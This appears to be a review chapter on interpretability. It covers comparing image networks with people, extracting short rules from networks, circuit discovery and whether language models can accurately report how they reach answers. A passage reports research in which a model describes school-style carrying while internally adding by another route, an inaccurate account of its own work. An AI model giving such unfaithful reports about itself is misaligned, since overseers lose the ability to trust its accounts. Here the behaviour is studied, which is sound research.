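Another way to compare a network with a person is to see whether they make mistakes on the same photographs. Two judges who are usually right will agree most of the time whatever cues they use, so the measure has to subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann proposed one in 2020 under the name error consistency. If one judge is right with probability p and the other with probability q, and their errors are independent, they are both right or both wrong on a share of photographs equal to

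expected = p·q + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Error consistency compares this with the share observed:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Suppose a person and a network each get 90 of 100 photographs right. If their errors are independent, the expected share of photographs that both get right or both get wrong is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

| Photographs both get wrong | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
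| 0 | 80% | −0.11 |
| 1 | 82% | 0 |
| 6 | 92% | 0.56 |
| 10 | 100% | 1 |

The accuracy is 90% in every row. In the 2020 experiments, convolutional networks made much the same mistakes even when their designs differed, but their mistakes matched people's only slightly more often than chance would predict. Burgert and colleagues cite later work in which even robust networks made different mistakes from people.

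This limits what anyone can conclude from the close match between CLIP and people in the shuffling experiment. If each gets 75 of 100 shuffled photographs right, they might miss the same 25 or two sets of 25 with no overlap. κ would be 1 in the first case and −0.33 in the second, but average accuracy would be the same in both.

A network that gets 99% of pet photographs right makes too few mistakes for a stable estimate of error consistency, so researchers use distorted or unusual pictures. Even a high value is only indirect evidence that a network and a person use the same cues, because both may fail on a photograph that is too dark for anyone to judge.

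### Whether networks are converging

If different networks arrive at the same internal description of the world, that description might be the natural one, and people might share it. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola argued that networks are converging on a shared description. They found that more capable networks represent data more similarly, even when one network handles pictures and the other text. They attribute this to all the data coming from the same world, so the better networks model it, the less room they have to differ.

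Huh and colleagues compared networks by checking whether the same pictures were similar in each. For example, a photograph of a cat can be matched with the ten pictures that produce the most similar internal activity in one network, and then with the ten that do so in the other. If six pictures appear on both lists, the photograph scores 0.6. The average score over many photographs measures how similar the two networks are. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that even the best scores between picture and text networks were far below 1.

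Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, object that many measures of similarity between networks rise with network size even when there is no real similarity. They shuffled the pairing between the two networks' pictures to estimate the score expected by chance, and corrected for it. Most of the apparent convergence in overall structure then disappeared, but agreement about which items are close neighbours remained.

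In its last layers, EVA-CLIP, a large network that did well on the pairs of rearranged pictures, represents two wolves made of different pieces as more alike than a wolf and an elephant made of the same pieces. ResNet-50 represents the wolf and elephant with shared pieces as more alike in every layer. The two networks therefore differ in which pictures they represent as similar, although they may agree about most ordinary photographs.

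If networks converged on the same cues, that wouldn't prove the cues are sound, either. Networks also seem to share many of the faint patterns behind adversarial examples, and people mostly don't use those patterns.

### Teaching networks what people find similar

To learn which things people see as alike, researchers usually show them three pictures and ask them to pick the odd one out. For a network, researchers compute the similarity of each pair from its internal activity and count the picture outside the most similar pair as its choice. Given a cat on a sofa, a dog on a lawn and an empty sofa, most people would presumably pick the empty sofa. A network whose internal activity for the first picture mostly reflects the furniture would pick the dog.

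Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues used this task in *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2023) and found that the training data and objective affected agreement with people much more than network size did. This fits the results for CLIP. In 2025, Muttenthaler and another group trained a network to imitate people's choices, then used it to adjust several large image networks. The adjusted networks agreed more with people on new similarity tasks and did better on some unfamiliar kinds of picture.

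That improvement suggests that people's sense of similarity contains useful information that ordinary training misses. But this information is about which things belong together, so a network could place cats near dogs and far from sofas, as people do, and still detect cats by their fur.

### Separating "same answer" from "same cue"

A decisive test would begin with new photographs that a person and a network both classify correctly, then change one cue at a time and record which changes alter each answer. Here is a made-up example with one photograph of a cat on a sofa:

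| Change to the photograph | Person | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | cat | cat | cat |
| Give it a dog's fur | cat | cat | dog |
| Give it a dog's ears and muzzle | dog | dog | cat |
| Replace the sofa with a lawn | cat | cat | cat |

All three give the same answer to the original, but only network A responds to the changes as the person does. Researchers could apply the formula for error consistency over many photographs by counting whether each change alters the person's answer, the network's, both or neither. This would identify networks that lose as much accuracy as people do on average, but on different photographs.

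Each existing experiment supplies part of this test. Burgert and colleagues changed several cues separately but compared people and networks by their averages. Doshi and colleagues controlled the arrangement of parts very tightly but did not change other cues. Kim and colleagues checked that people could recognise each cue. Any such test needs this check, because otherwise a person's unchanged answer might only mean that the new fur was too faint to notice. The test would also have to change cues together, since a classifier like the one with weights of 2 and 3 gives the right answer when either cue is missing and fails only when both are.

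A single clear difference in how a network and a person respond to altered photographs would show that they use different cues. Identical responses would be weaker evidence that they use the same ones, because the test covers only the cues that researchers thought to change. Researchers can change fur, ears and sofas because they can already name these cues. To test the faint patterns that adversarial attacks exploit, they would first have to find those patterns in the network.

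## How short can a description be and still do the network's work?

A list of the cues a network uses becomes a rule only when it specifies how the cues combine into an answer. Anyone can then apply the rule to new photographs and compare its answers with the network's. Lillicrap and Kording argued that no short rule would match a network that recognises objects well. Researchers can test this by writing shorter substitutes for a network and measuring how much of its behaviour each one reproduces.

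### Fidelity and length

A substitute's fidelity is the share of inputs on which it gives the network's answer, and its description length is how much writing it takes, counted in bits, rules or yes-or-no tests. Suppose a network has labelled 1,000 photographs, and someone has recorded whether each animal has a long muzzle and whether a lead is visible:

| Muzzle | Lead | Photographs | Network answers "cat" | Network answers "dog" |
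|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Yes | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| Long | No | 300 | 15 | 285 |
| Short | Yes | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Short | No | 500 | 480 | 20 |

Three short descriptions of the network do very differently:

- "Always cat" needs no tests and matches the network on 505 photographs, or 50.5%.
- "Dog if the muzzle is long, otherwise cat" needs one test and matches on 925, or 92.5%.
- "Dog if the muzzle is long or there is a lead, otherwise cat" needs two tests and matches on 955, or 95.5%.

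The test for muzzles adds 42 points of fidelity and the test for leads adds 3. No rule that uses only muzzles and leads can do better, because it has to give the same answer for every photograph in a row of the table. Matching the network on the other 45 photographs takes either a new property or a list of 45 exceptions. The list would raise fidelity on the photographs in the table to 100%, but each exception adds only a tenth of a point and doesn't help with new photographs.

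Fidelity measures how often a rule agrees with the network, which is different from how often the rule is right. If the network is right about 98% of the animals, a rule with 95.5% fidelity could be right about anything from 93.5% to 97.5% of them, depending on how many of the network's mistakes it repeats.

High fidelity is also easy to get when the network is very accurate. A shelter's records of each animal's species would agree with a 99% accurate network on 99% of photographs, but they contain no information about the network and would differ from it on every mistake. A description of the network's own rule therefore has to match its answers on photographs it gets wrong and on photographs altered to separate the cues.

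### Fitting answers or analysing weights

There are two main ways to extract a rule from a network, which *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) calls pedagogical and decompositional. A pedagogical method treats the network as a black box, collects its outputs for many inputs, and fits a readable model such as a decision tree to those outputs. Because the network can label as many new inputs as the researcher wants, an early program called TREPAN had the network label extra examples while it chose the questions in its tree.

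A decompositional method works out from the weights what each neuron does, then combines these results into rules for the whole network. Lal and Mithal report that these rules are usually more faithful to the network but harder to understand.

Their own method is decompositional, and they illustrate it with a tiny network that decides whether a tomato is ripe. Each input is 1 if the description applies and 0 if it doesn't:

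n1 = rectifier(4·red + yellow + small + 2·medium + 2·big − 5)

n2 = rectifier(3·red + 2·yellow + 2·small + 3·medium + 3·big − 5)

The network outputs "ripe" if n1 + n2 − 1 is at least zero. For a big red tomato, n1 is 4 + 2 − 5 = 1 and n2 is 3 + 3 − 5 = 1, so the total is 1. A medium red tomato gives the same result. For a small red tomato or a yellow one of any size, both neurons give 0 and the total is −1. The network's rule is therefore "ripe if red and not small", which matches its output on all six possible tomatoes, a fidelity of 100%.

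NN2Rules extends this to larger networks. A rectifier either passes on its weighted sum or gives zero, so the program can divide the inputs into groups in which every neuron is a simple weighted sum, and write a rule for each group. But if a neuron takes input from ten others and each of those has ten rules, there can be 10^10 combinations to check. To reduce the work, Lal and Mithal make every rule list the features in the same order, which lets the program skip combinations of rules that contradict each other. A list of rules that matches the network exactly can still be very long, because it has to cover every small difference in the network's behaviour.

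The tomato rule is also readable only because its inputs have names, which pixels don't.

### Flowers and handwritten digits

In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (2017), Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton applied the pedagogical approach to handwritten digits. An ordinary decision tree sends an input down one branch at each question, whereas a soft tree computes a weighted sum of all the pixels at each branching point and converts it into a probability for each branch. Each path through the tree ends in a fixed set of probabilities for the ten digits.

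The convolutional network classified 99.21% of the test digits correctly. A soft decision tree trained only on the correct labels reached 94.45%, and one also trained on the network's answers reached 96.76%, which closed about half the gap. The network's answers are probabilities, so they can include useful details such as how much a badly written 3 looks like an 8.

The tree is easier to follow than the network, since it is eight levels deep and any one path takes only eight decisions. But it is not a short description, because each decision uses 784 pixel weights and the tree has 255 branching points, or about 200,000 weights in all.

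Geng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks*, looked inside the network instead. For each category, their method finds the neurons that contribute most to the answer and gives each one a threshold, which turns its activity into a yes-or-no condition. It then lists every combination of yeses and noes that pictures from that category produce. The method assigns a new picture to the category if it fits a combination on that list and none on the other categories' lists.

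They first tried this on a small network that identifies three species of iris from four measurements. One combination covered 39 of the 40 training flowers of the first species, and another covered 38 of the 39 of the third. The extracted rules gave the same pattern of right and wrong answers as the network. The network had no neurons specific to the middle species, *versicolor*, and recognised it when it found no evidence for the other two. A cat-and-dog network could likewise have neurons specific to cats but none specific to dogs, and answer "dog" when it finds no evidence for a cat.

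The lists grew much longer for handwritten digits. For a network with four layers of 256 neurons, Geng and colleagues needed an average of about 1,640 combinations per digit, or more than 16,000 in all. Accuracy on new digits fell from 97.64% to 89.38%, and each condition still referred to a neuron's activity. When they replaced these conditions with a check a person could follow, counting how many of a picture's bright pixels overlapped a template, accuracy was 83.44%.

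### A decision tree for cats and dogs

Pears and Sharma (2025), in *Generating Human-Interpretable Rules from Convolutional Neural Networks*, extracted a very short rule for telling cats from dogs. They adapted VGG-16, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, to the 25,000 labelled photographs from the Kaggle contest. Retraining the last layers left only two of the final 512 filters active. For each photograph, they drew a box around the 5% of pixels where a filter responded most strongly and recorded the box's perimeter, area and aspect ratio. They then trained a decision tree on these measurements.

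The tree has at most three questions on any path, and all of them use measurements from one filter, number 94. It classified 87.6% of photographs correctly, compared with 93.1% for the network. Pears and Sharma condensed it into two tests:

- If the box's aspect ratio is above 0.644, answer "dog".
- Otherwise, answer "cat" if its area is at most 757.5 and "dog" if it is larger.

Pears and Sharma report the tree's accuracy but not its fidelity. The accuracy figures for the tree and the network limit what that fidelity could be, if both come from the same photographs. The network was wrong on 6.9% and the tree on 12.4%. With only two possible answers, they disagreed whenever exactly one of them was wrong, which happened on at least 5.5% of photographs and at most 19.3%. The tree's fidelity was therefore between 80.7% and 94.5%.

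Pears and Sharma interpret the marked region as the animal's face and conclude that dogs have longer, larger faces than cats, but the measurements don't fit this rule very well. The pictures were 128 by 128 pixels, so the strongest 5% comes to about 819 pixels, which could hardly all fit in a box with an area of 757.5. A "small face" under this rule is probably a photograph in which the marked pixels formed several separate patches. Pears and Sharma acknowledge having trouble matching the regions to parts of the body, because the animals' positions and distances from the camera varied so much.

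The rule is also short only because VGG-16 does most of the computation, as the face detectors did for Parkhi and colleagues' linear rule. To apply the two tests to a photograph, someone must first run it through the network to get the response of filter 94.

### Rules for a thousand categories

Geng and colleagues also applied their method to ResNet-50 and all of ImageNet, using 15 neurons for each category, just before the final answer. The rules got 71.27% right, compared with 76.13% for the network. They averaged 236 combinations per category, or about 236,000 combinations of 15 conditions each across the 1,000 categories.

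To name the conditions, they found the part of each picture that activated a neuron most, covered it up, and checked whether the condition changed from yes to no. Then they looked at these parts and decided what the parts had in common. For the English springer, a breed of spaniel, this produced a rule built from only three words, nose, ears and legs: a picture with all three is an English springer. The rule fitted all 892 springer pictures they checked.

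Cats and most other dogs also have a nose, ears and legs. The neurons behind the rule must respond to something more specific than those words, or the network couldn't distinguish a springer from another breed of spaniel. The short version is readable because it leaves out the information the network uses to classify.

The names can also be wrong. The corresponding rule for garbage trucks requires tires, a truck body and a truck head, and the "truck body" seems to be neuron 1196. Elsewhere, Geng and colleagues say the same neuron responds to a truck's surroundings, such as the road, a lawn or buildings. If that description is right, part of the garbage truck rule depends on the truck's surroundings rather than its body.

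| Network | Substitute | Network's accuracy | Substitute's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (Frosst and Hinton) | Soft tree with 255 branching points | 99.2% | 96.8% |
| Digits (Geng and colleagues) | About 1,640 combinations per digit | 97.6% | 89.4% |
| Cats and dogs (Pears and Sharma) | Tree with three levels, using one filter | 93.1% | 87.6% |
| ImageNet (Geng and colleagues) | 236 combinations per category, using 15 neurons each | 76.1% | 71.3% |

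The ImageNet rules lose less accuracy than the digit rules from the same method, even though classifying ImageNet images is much harder. This is probably because the ImageNet rules start at the network's last layer, after nearly all the processing, while the digit rules start near the pixels. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor way to compare extracted rules, because a rule that starts later in the network accounts for less of its processing.

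### Keeping only the connections that matter

Researchers who study circuits keep the network and look for the smallest part of it that can do a given job. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) does this for vision transformers. In each layer, attention heads move information between image patches, and another block processes each patch separately. These components add their outputs to a running total, which later components take as input. A connection is one component's contribution to a later component's input, so researchers can change it and leave everything else alone.

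Their method, activation patching, compares two versions of a photograph. One shows an object, such as a tabby cat. In the other, software has replaced the cat with plausible background, a process called inpainting. The researchers run the network on both versions and record the value each connection carries. Then they go through the connections one at a time, replacing the value from the photograph with the cat by the value from the one without it. If the score for "tabby cat" falls by more than a set limit, they restore the original value and keep that connection in the circuit. Otherwise, they leave the replacement in place.

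Suppose three connections lead directly to the score, and the limit is 0.2:

| Connection | Value with the cat | Value without the cat | Fall in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| B | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

Only A stays in the circuit, and the score falls from 7.0 to 6.9. Connection C adds 0.8 to the score but isn't part of the circuit, because its value is the same without the cat. It might carry evidence from a sofa. Żukowska and colleagues deliberately leave out background evidence so that the circuit describes how the network recognises the object. But a circuit for cats could therefore look sound even if the network relied heavily on sofas.

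They call a circuit faithful if the network keeps its accuracy, within a small margin, when only the circuit's connections carry information about the object. On ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, they kept nearly perfect accuracy on the target category with fewer than 10% of the connections. The best existing method needed up to ten times as many for similar accuracy.

This is a narrower meaning of "faithful" than correctly identifying what produces the network's answer. A circuit that answered "tabby cat" to every picture would have perfect accuracy on tabby cats. Żukowska and colleagues partly address this problem by combining the circuits for two categories, and report that the combination can tell the two apart without further training.

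The researchers have better evidence from an experiment with CLIP, which can mistake a photograph for whatever word someone has written on it. With large text, this happened 39.1% of the time. They traced the mistake to a circuit and weakened the signal for written text along its connections. The rate fell to 2.8%, while accuracy on photographs without text fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. Doing the same to random connections reduced the mistakes much less, so the circuit seems to include the connections that produce them.

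A circuit this small is still much too big to read as a written rule. ViT-B has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, which makes about 2,040 connections of the kinds that Żukowska and colleagues count, and a tenth of that is about 200. A diagram of 200 connections shows which components affect which others, but not what information passes between them. Each connection carries hundreds of numbers for every patch of the picture, and the connected components keep all their weights. By contrast, Olah and colleagues could describe the dog-head circuit in InceptionV1 as a procedure because they could name what each unit responded to.

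### Circuits that change with the photographs

If a circuit is the network's rule for a category, researchers should find the same circuit whichever photographs they use. Żukowska and colleagues tested this by finding 20 circuits per category, each from a different sample of 128 photographs. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both, divided by the number in at least one. The overlap between circuits for the same category was typically between 0.6 and 0.8.

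For two circuits with 200 connections each, a score of 0.7 means they share about 165 connections and each has about 35 of its own. Much of the circuit is therefore stable, but a description based on a single run would include a fair number of connections that another run would leave out. The overlap increased with the number of photographs, and connections from attention heads varied the most.

Żukowska and colleagues think the variation reflects real redundancy in the network. Suppose two connections carry the same evidence and the network needs only one. A program that tests one of them first will discard it, because the other is enough, and must then keep the other. If a small difference in the photographs tips an early decision the other way, the program keeps the first one instead. If they are right, there is no single correct circuit, and a connection missing from a circuit can still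 be able to do the job. They also accept that small early differences in the search can grow into larger ones, so some of the variation may come from the method.

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) keep only the stable parts of a circuit. They delete most of the photographs at random, find a circuit from those that remain, and repeat this many times. A neuron or connection enters the final circuit only if it appears in a large enough share of the runs.

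This gives a mathematical guarantee. Suppose each photograph has a 90% chance of deletion, and a neuron appears in more than 90% of the runs. Now someone replaces four of the photographs. The random deletions remove all four in 0.9^4, or about 66%, of the runs, and the replacements make no difference to those. They can affect at most the other 34%, so the neuron still appears in more than 56% of the runs, which is a majority. With five replacements, the figure falls to 49% and the guarantee no longer holds. In general, the number of changes r that the guarantee covers is

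r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down

where τ is the required share of runs and p is the chance of deletion. A higher chance of deletion protects against more changes, but leaves fewer photographs in each run.

The certified circuits were also up to 56% more accurate than ordinary circuits on unfamiliar kinds of pictures, with up to 41% fewer neurons. For the African crocodile, the method kept a neuron that responds to teeth and dropped one that responds to birds.

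But a stable circuit can still contain a shortcut. If nearly all the crocodile photographs show a riverbank, replacing four of them leaves the riverbank in the rest, and a neuron that responds to it could easily pass the stability test. The guarantee is useful for ruling out cues that depend on a handful of photographs, but it doesn't rule out the most troublesome cues, which appear in nearly all of them.

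### Starting from a known algorithm

Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026), in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, start with an algorithm that people already understand and set a network's weights so that it carries out exactly that algorithm. They then train the network while keeping it close to that starting point, so they don't have to decode a finished network. They tried this on a texture task, which is narrower than recognising objects.

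Their algorithm, the scattering transform, uses filters shaped like short waves, each suited to one scale and direction. Applying two of them, ψ1 and ψ2, to a picture x gives

average of | |x ⋆ ψ1| ⋆ ψ2 |

where ⋆ means sliding a filter across the picture and the vertical bars mean taking the size of the response without its sign. The first filter detects ripples of one kind, and the second detects patterns in where those ripples are strong. Averaging over a wide area suits textures, because one patch of gravel looks much like the next. A linear classifier then names the texture from these averages.

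During training, the researchers add a penalty to the loss, equal to λ times the squared distance between the current weights and the original ones. A large λ keeps the network close to the algorithm. The table gives accuracy on DTD, a varied collection of texture photographs:

| | With 10% of the training pictures | With all of them |
|---|---|---|
| Original algorithm, filters unchanged | 17.2% | 35.4% |
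| Trained filters, strong penalty | 19.1% | 40.8% |
| Trained filters, no penalty | 19.3% | 43.3% |
| Same design, random starting weights | 11.1% | 34.1% |

With all the pictures, keeping the filters close to the algorithm lowered the score by about 2.5 points, while leaving them unchanged lowered it by nearly 8. Zhang and colleagues then checked whether the trained filters still matched their description. They found the wave that best fitted each filter and compared its scale and direction with those of the original. The scale and direction had hardly changed with the strong penalty, but without it they changed substantially on three of the four collections tested.

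This is closer to a complete account than any of the extracted rules, because every filter has a known purpose. But the account is only approximate once training has altered the filters, and even the best version misclassified more than half the pictures in DTD. On the least texture-like of the four collections, a rival design did better once it had enough training pictures. Such an algorithm might describe a cat's fur quite well, but averaging over wide areas loses most of the information about how the parts of its face fit together.

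### What would count as evidence of a short rule

Someone could refute the claim that no short rule exists by writing one. To be convincing, the rule would have to fit on a few pages, including the definitions of its terms, so a rule that mentions filter 94 would have to explain how to compute that filter's response. The rule would also have to agree with the network on around 99% of new photographs, and on most of the photographs that the network gets wrong or that researchers have altered so that cues conflict.

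It is hard to show that no short description reproduces a network's answers. Nearly all of the 2^10,000 ways to sort 10,000 photographs into cats and dogs have no description of 1,000 bits or less, because there are fewer than 2^1,001 such descriptions. But this doesn't show that a good network's answers lack one, because they follow the animals closely and are far from a random choice among those ways. Mathematicians have also proved that no program can find the shortest description in every case, so a failed search may have missed one.

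A failed search would be more informative if researchers knew what it could find. They could write cat-and-dog rules with 10, 100 and 1,000 clauses, train networks to imitate them, and see whether an extraction method recovers each rule. Suppose the method reliably recovered all of them but found no accurate rule with fewer than 1,000 clauses for an ordinary network. That would be good evidence that the ordinary network's rule is long, at least in the method's vocabulary. Researchers could then repeat the search with other vocabularies, such as the dictionaries that sparse autoencoders learn, to see whether the rule gets shorter.

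## Can a system report the rule it has learned?

Extracting a rule from a network takes a lot of work, much of which would be unnecessary if the system could state the rule. An image classifier can't, because its only outputs are "cat" and "dog". People and language models can answer questions about how they reached a decision, so researchers can check their answers against what is known about the decision.

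### What people can say about their own rules

In 1967 the psychologist Arthur Reber had people memorise strings of letters produced by an artificial grammar, a set of rules for which letters can follow which. For example, a grammar might require every string to start with T, continue with any number of S's (including none), and end in V or XX. TSSV and TXX fit that grammar, but TSX doesn't. Reber didn't tell people that the strings followed rules until they had finished memorising them. They then sorted new strings by whether they fitted the rules, and were right about 79% of the time, against 50% for guessing. But they could not state the rules. Reber had measured in the laboratory the kind of tacit skill that Polanyi described.

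People may have been using simpler rules than Reber's. In 1984 Dulany, Carlson and Dewey asked people to mark the part of each string that made it acceptable or unacceptable, and the marks accounted for most of their answers. Someone who accepts strings because they start with "TS" can report that rule even if they can't state the whole grammar.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected cases where people gave wrong reasons for their behavior. In one, they asked shoppers which of four pairs of stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but 40% chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. No one gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their choices using common ideas about what usually causes such choices. In several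 of their studies, outsiders who only heard about the situation gave much the same explanations as the people who had been in it.

### Asking language models for a known rule

A language model is a network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) introduces ArticulateRules, a test built from rules the researchers already knew. Each input is a string of five words, such as "song rome rain snow paris". The model sees dozens of inputs labelled true or false according to a rule such as "contains the word 'paris'". It has to label a new input and, in a separate task, state the rule.

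Many rules could produce correct labels on ordinary inputs, so the researchers also tested altered inputs. They replaced "paris" with "parisian", for example, or misspelled a word that the rule depended on. The test has 29 kinds of rule and 15 kinds of alteration.

GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, needed extra training before it could label the inputs reliably. The researchers kept ten rules that it had learned perfectly on ordinary inputs and trained it on altered inputs until it labeled more than 90% of both kinds correctly. It still never stated any of the ten rules correctly. After training on 500 correct explanations of other rules, it still never stated seven of the ten, and it stated only one correctly more than 15% of the time. Choosing between a correct and an incorrect statement was easier, but even after training, GPT-3 chose correctly more than 90% of the time for only four rules.

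GPT-4, released in 2023, stated the rule correctly 72% of the time with no extra training, compared with 7% for GPT-3 under the same conditions. Both figures cover only the three kinds of rule that each model labelled best.

Some of GPT-3's failures may resemble those of Reber's participants. When the researchers left formatting changes out of GPT-3's training, it exceeded 90% accuracy on inputs with such changes for only three of the ten rules, so it may not have been using exactly the intended rules. Sherburn and colleagues would have accepted a different rule if it described GPT-3's answers well, but such a rule could be complicated and hard to put into words.

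GPT-4's success is also difficult to interpret. The labelled examples were in the prompt when it stated the rule, so it could have worked the rule out from them instead of introspecting. Sherburn and colleagues accept that their test can't distinguish the two. They did most of the work by June 2023, and both models are long out of date. Newer models would very probably score higher, but the same two explanations would apply.

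### Checking a stated rule against the answers

In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) gave GPT-4 a task that psychologists had already used with people. The model had to work out which coloured shapes a made-up word, "wudsy", applies to. For each of 112 rules, the researchers showed it labelled sets of shapes one after another, and it had to state its current rule before labelling each new set. They turned the stated rules into code and compared the code's labels with GPT-4's.

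For the 34 rules that only combined an object's own properties, such as "circle or blue", the labels matched 96.3% of the time, but GPT-4's final rule was equivalent to the true one in only 44.1% of cases. For instance, when the true rule was "blue or small", GPT-4 gave "small triangle or rectangle", which fitted 70% of the known labels. That answer is wrong, but it could still be a faithful report if GPT-4 was using that rule.

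Loo and colleagues think the simplest explanation of the 96.3% is that the stated rule and the labels come from the same internal representation. But GPT-4 wrote the rule first, and a language model's earlier output becomes part of its input, so it could have labelled the shapes by following the rule it had just written. This result therefore shows that GPT-4 can apply a rule it has stated, but it is much weaker evidence of how GPT-4 labels shapes when nobody asks for a rule.

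There is some evidence that GPT-4 labels objects differently when it is also asked for the rule. On these 34 rules, it labeled 98.7% of the later objects correctly without that request and 93.4% with it. Asking for the labels in one conversation and the rule in another would be a fairer test.

### Training models to explain themselves

A model might be able to describe its decisions but never have learned to. Researchers can train it on correct descriptions if they have another way to find out what affected its answers.

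Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, trained models to name the word in a text that most affected their answer. To find that word, they blanked out each word in turn and noted which blank most reduced the probability of the model's answer. In "I hate waking up early", that word might be "hate". To test an explanation, they blanked out the word the model named and checked in a separate session whether its answer changed.

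When judging whether short texts were positive or negative, the larger of their two models named a word that passed this test 14.0% of the time before training and 25.5% afterwards. Even the words the researchers had found by trying every blank passed only 30.4% of the time, because most texts have no single decisive word. Training the model on correct classifications instead left the score at 14.1%, so the improvement came from the explanations. Across both models, three tasks and three styles of explanation, training on explanations raised 15 of the 18 scores.

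A model might pass this test without any access to its own workings, because anyone can guess that "hate" makes a text negative. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) therefore compared models that explained themselves with models that explained others. They gave Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: A". The hint changed its answer about half the time. The explaining model had to predict whether removing the hint would change Qwen3-8B's answer and, if so, to what.

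In a second task, the researchers replaced some of Qwen's internal activity with activity from a different sentence, and the explainer had to predict the effect on Qwen's output. The table shows the share of predictions that were completely correct.

| Explainer | Effect of removing a hint | Effect of replacing internal activity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, trained to explain Qwen | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama, trained to explain Qwen | 58.1% | 54.1% |
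| Qwen, without this training | 8.9% | 5.0% |

On the second task, Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model of about the same size, was also better than Qwen at explaining Llama, so Qwen was not simply the better explainer of both models. The untrained Qwen predicted in only 8.6% of cases that removing the hint would change the answer, so its ordinary self-explanations would have missed most of the hint's influence.

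Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own workings, meaning that a model can learn to explain itself better than other models can explain it. But two close relatives of Llama-3.1-8B did as well as it did at describing what activates entries in a dictionary learned from it. The advantage therefore seems to depend on having similar internal activity, and may not be exclusive to the model being explained.

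Success on the hint task has another explanation too. The trained copy of Qwen can predict what Qwen would answer without the hint by working out its own answer. This requires no insight into how either model reaches its answer.

### Adding one way and explaining another

In one clear case, a model's explanation of its arithmetic doesn't match its method. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, added 36 and 59, and found two routes that worked side by side. One estimated the total, and the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the total ends in 5. If the estimate narrows the total to ten consecutive numbers, such as 88 to 97, only 95 fits.

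When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method that schools teach: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. That method is correct, but the researchers found that the model had reached 95 differently, probably because it learned to add and to explain addition separately. People often explain carrying the 1 in writing, so training on their text teaches a model to produce such explanations. Training also rewards correct totals, whatever internal steps produce them.

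This is close to what Nisbett and Wilson found with the stockings. The explanation is a reasonable account of how someone would do the task, and the model could have given it without doing any addition itself.

### Which internal activity a model can put into words

A model may be able to report some of its internal activity but not the rest. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to find the reportable part in Anthropic's Claude models. For each word in a model's vocabulary, the researchers find the direction in its internal activity that makes the model more likely to produce that word, either immediately or later. Leaving out a rescaling step, the scores for all the words are

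scores = W·J·h

Here h is the activity in one layer, and J is a grid of numbers describing how a small change in that layer affects the final layer. W converts the final layer's activity into a score for each word. The researchers average J over a thousand texts so that a high score reflects activity that generally makes the model more likely to produce that word across texts.

To test whether these directions affect what the model reports, the researchers told it to pick a sport and then name it. The "soccer" direction scored highly just before the model answered. When they replaced that direction with the one for "rugby", the model named rugby.

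The directions were found by their effect on words, so it isn't surprising that they change words. A better test compares them with everything else the model represents about the same thing. The researchers recorded the model's pattern of activity for a concept and split it into a part made from a few word directions and a remainder. The word directions held only 6 to 7% of the pattern's variance. The researchers then swapped one concept for another using each part alone, at equal strength. The new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials with the word directions and 5% with the remainder.

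The model can use information without going through this reportable part. In one experiment, the researchers gave it a passage in Spanish along with a question or instruction about the passage. While it read the question or instruction, they replaced the "Spanish" direction with the one for "French":

| Task | Ordinary answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
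| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Continues in Spanish | Continues in Spanish |
| Say whether a sentence in another language interrupts it | Yes | Yes |

After the swap, the model labeled the passage as French but still continued it in fluent Spanish. It evidently named the language and chose Spanish words by different means.

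Another experiment used passages with lines of a fixed width. The model broke new lines at about the right place, so it must have kept track of line length, but no number appeared among the high-scoring words. When the model was asked for the length, numbers did appear, and in one case it answered 46. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed that answer to 65 but didn't move the line breaks. A model can therefore correctly report a fact that an automatic process uses without reporting how the process uses it.

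Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest word directions throughout a range of a model's layers. Multi-step reasoning fell to almost nothing, but the model could still sort texts into positive and negative about as well as before. If sorting cats from dogs works the same way, a model could do it with hardly any of the activity that it can put into words, and its explanation would have to come from somewhere else.

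The method misses some reportable activity because its basic form covers only concepts that the model represents with a single vocabulary item. In addition, the main results come from Anthropic's study of its own models. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, announces public code and a demonstration on open models that other researchers can use to check the method.

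### Telling a report from a good guess

A model that states its rule correctly may have some access to the process behind its answers, or it may infer a rule that fits its actual or predicted answers. The difference may not matter to a user who only wants to predict the next answer. But a rule inferred from ordinary cases can easily miss a cue, such as a sofa, that always appears with the animal.

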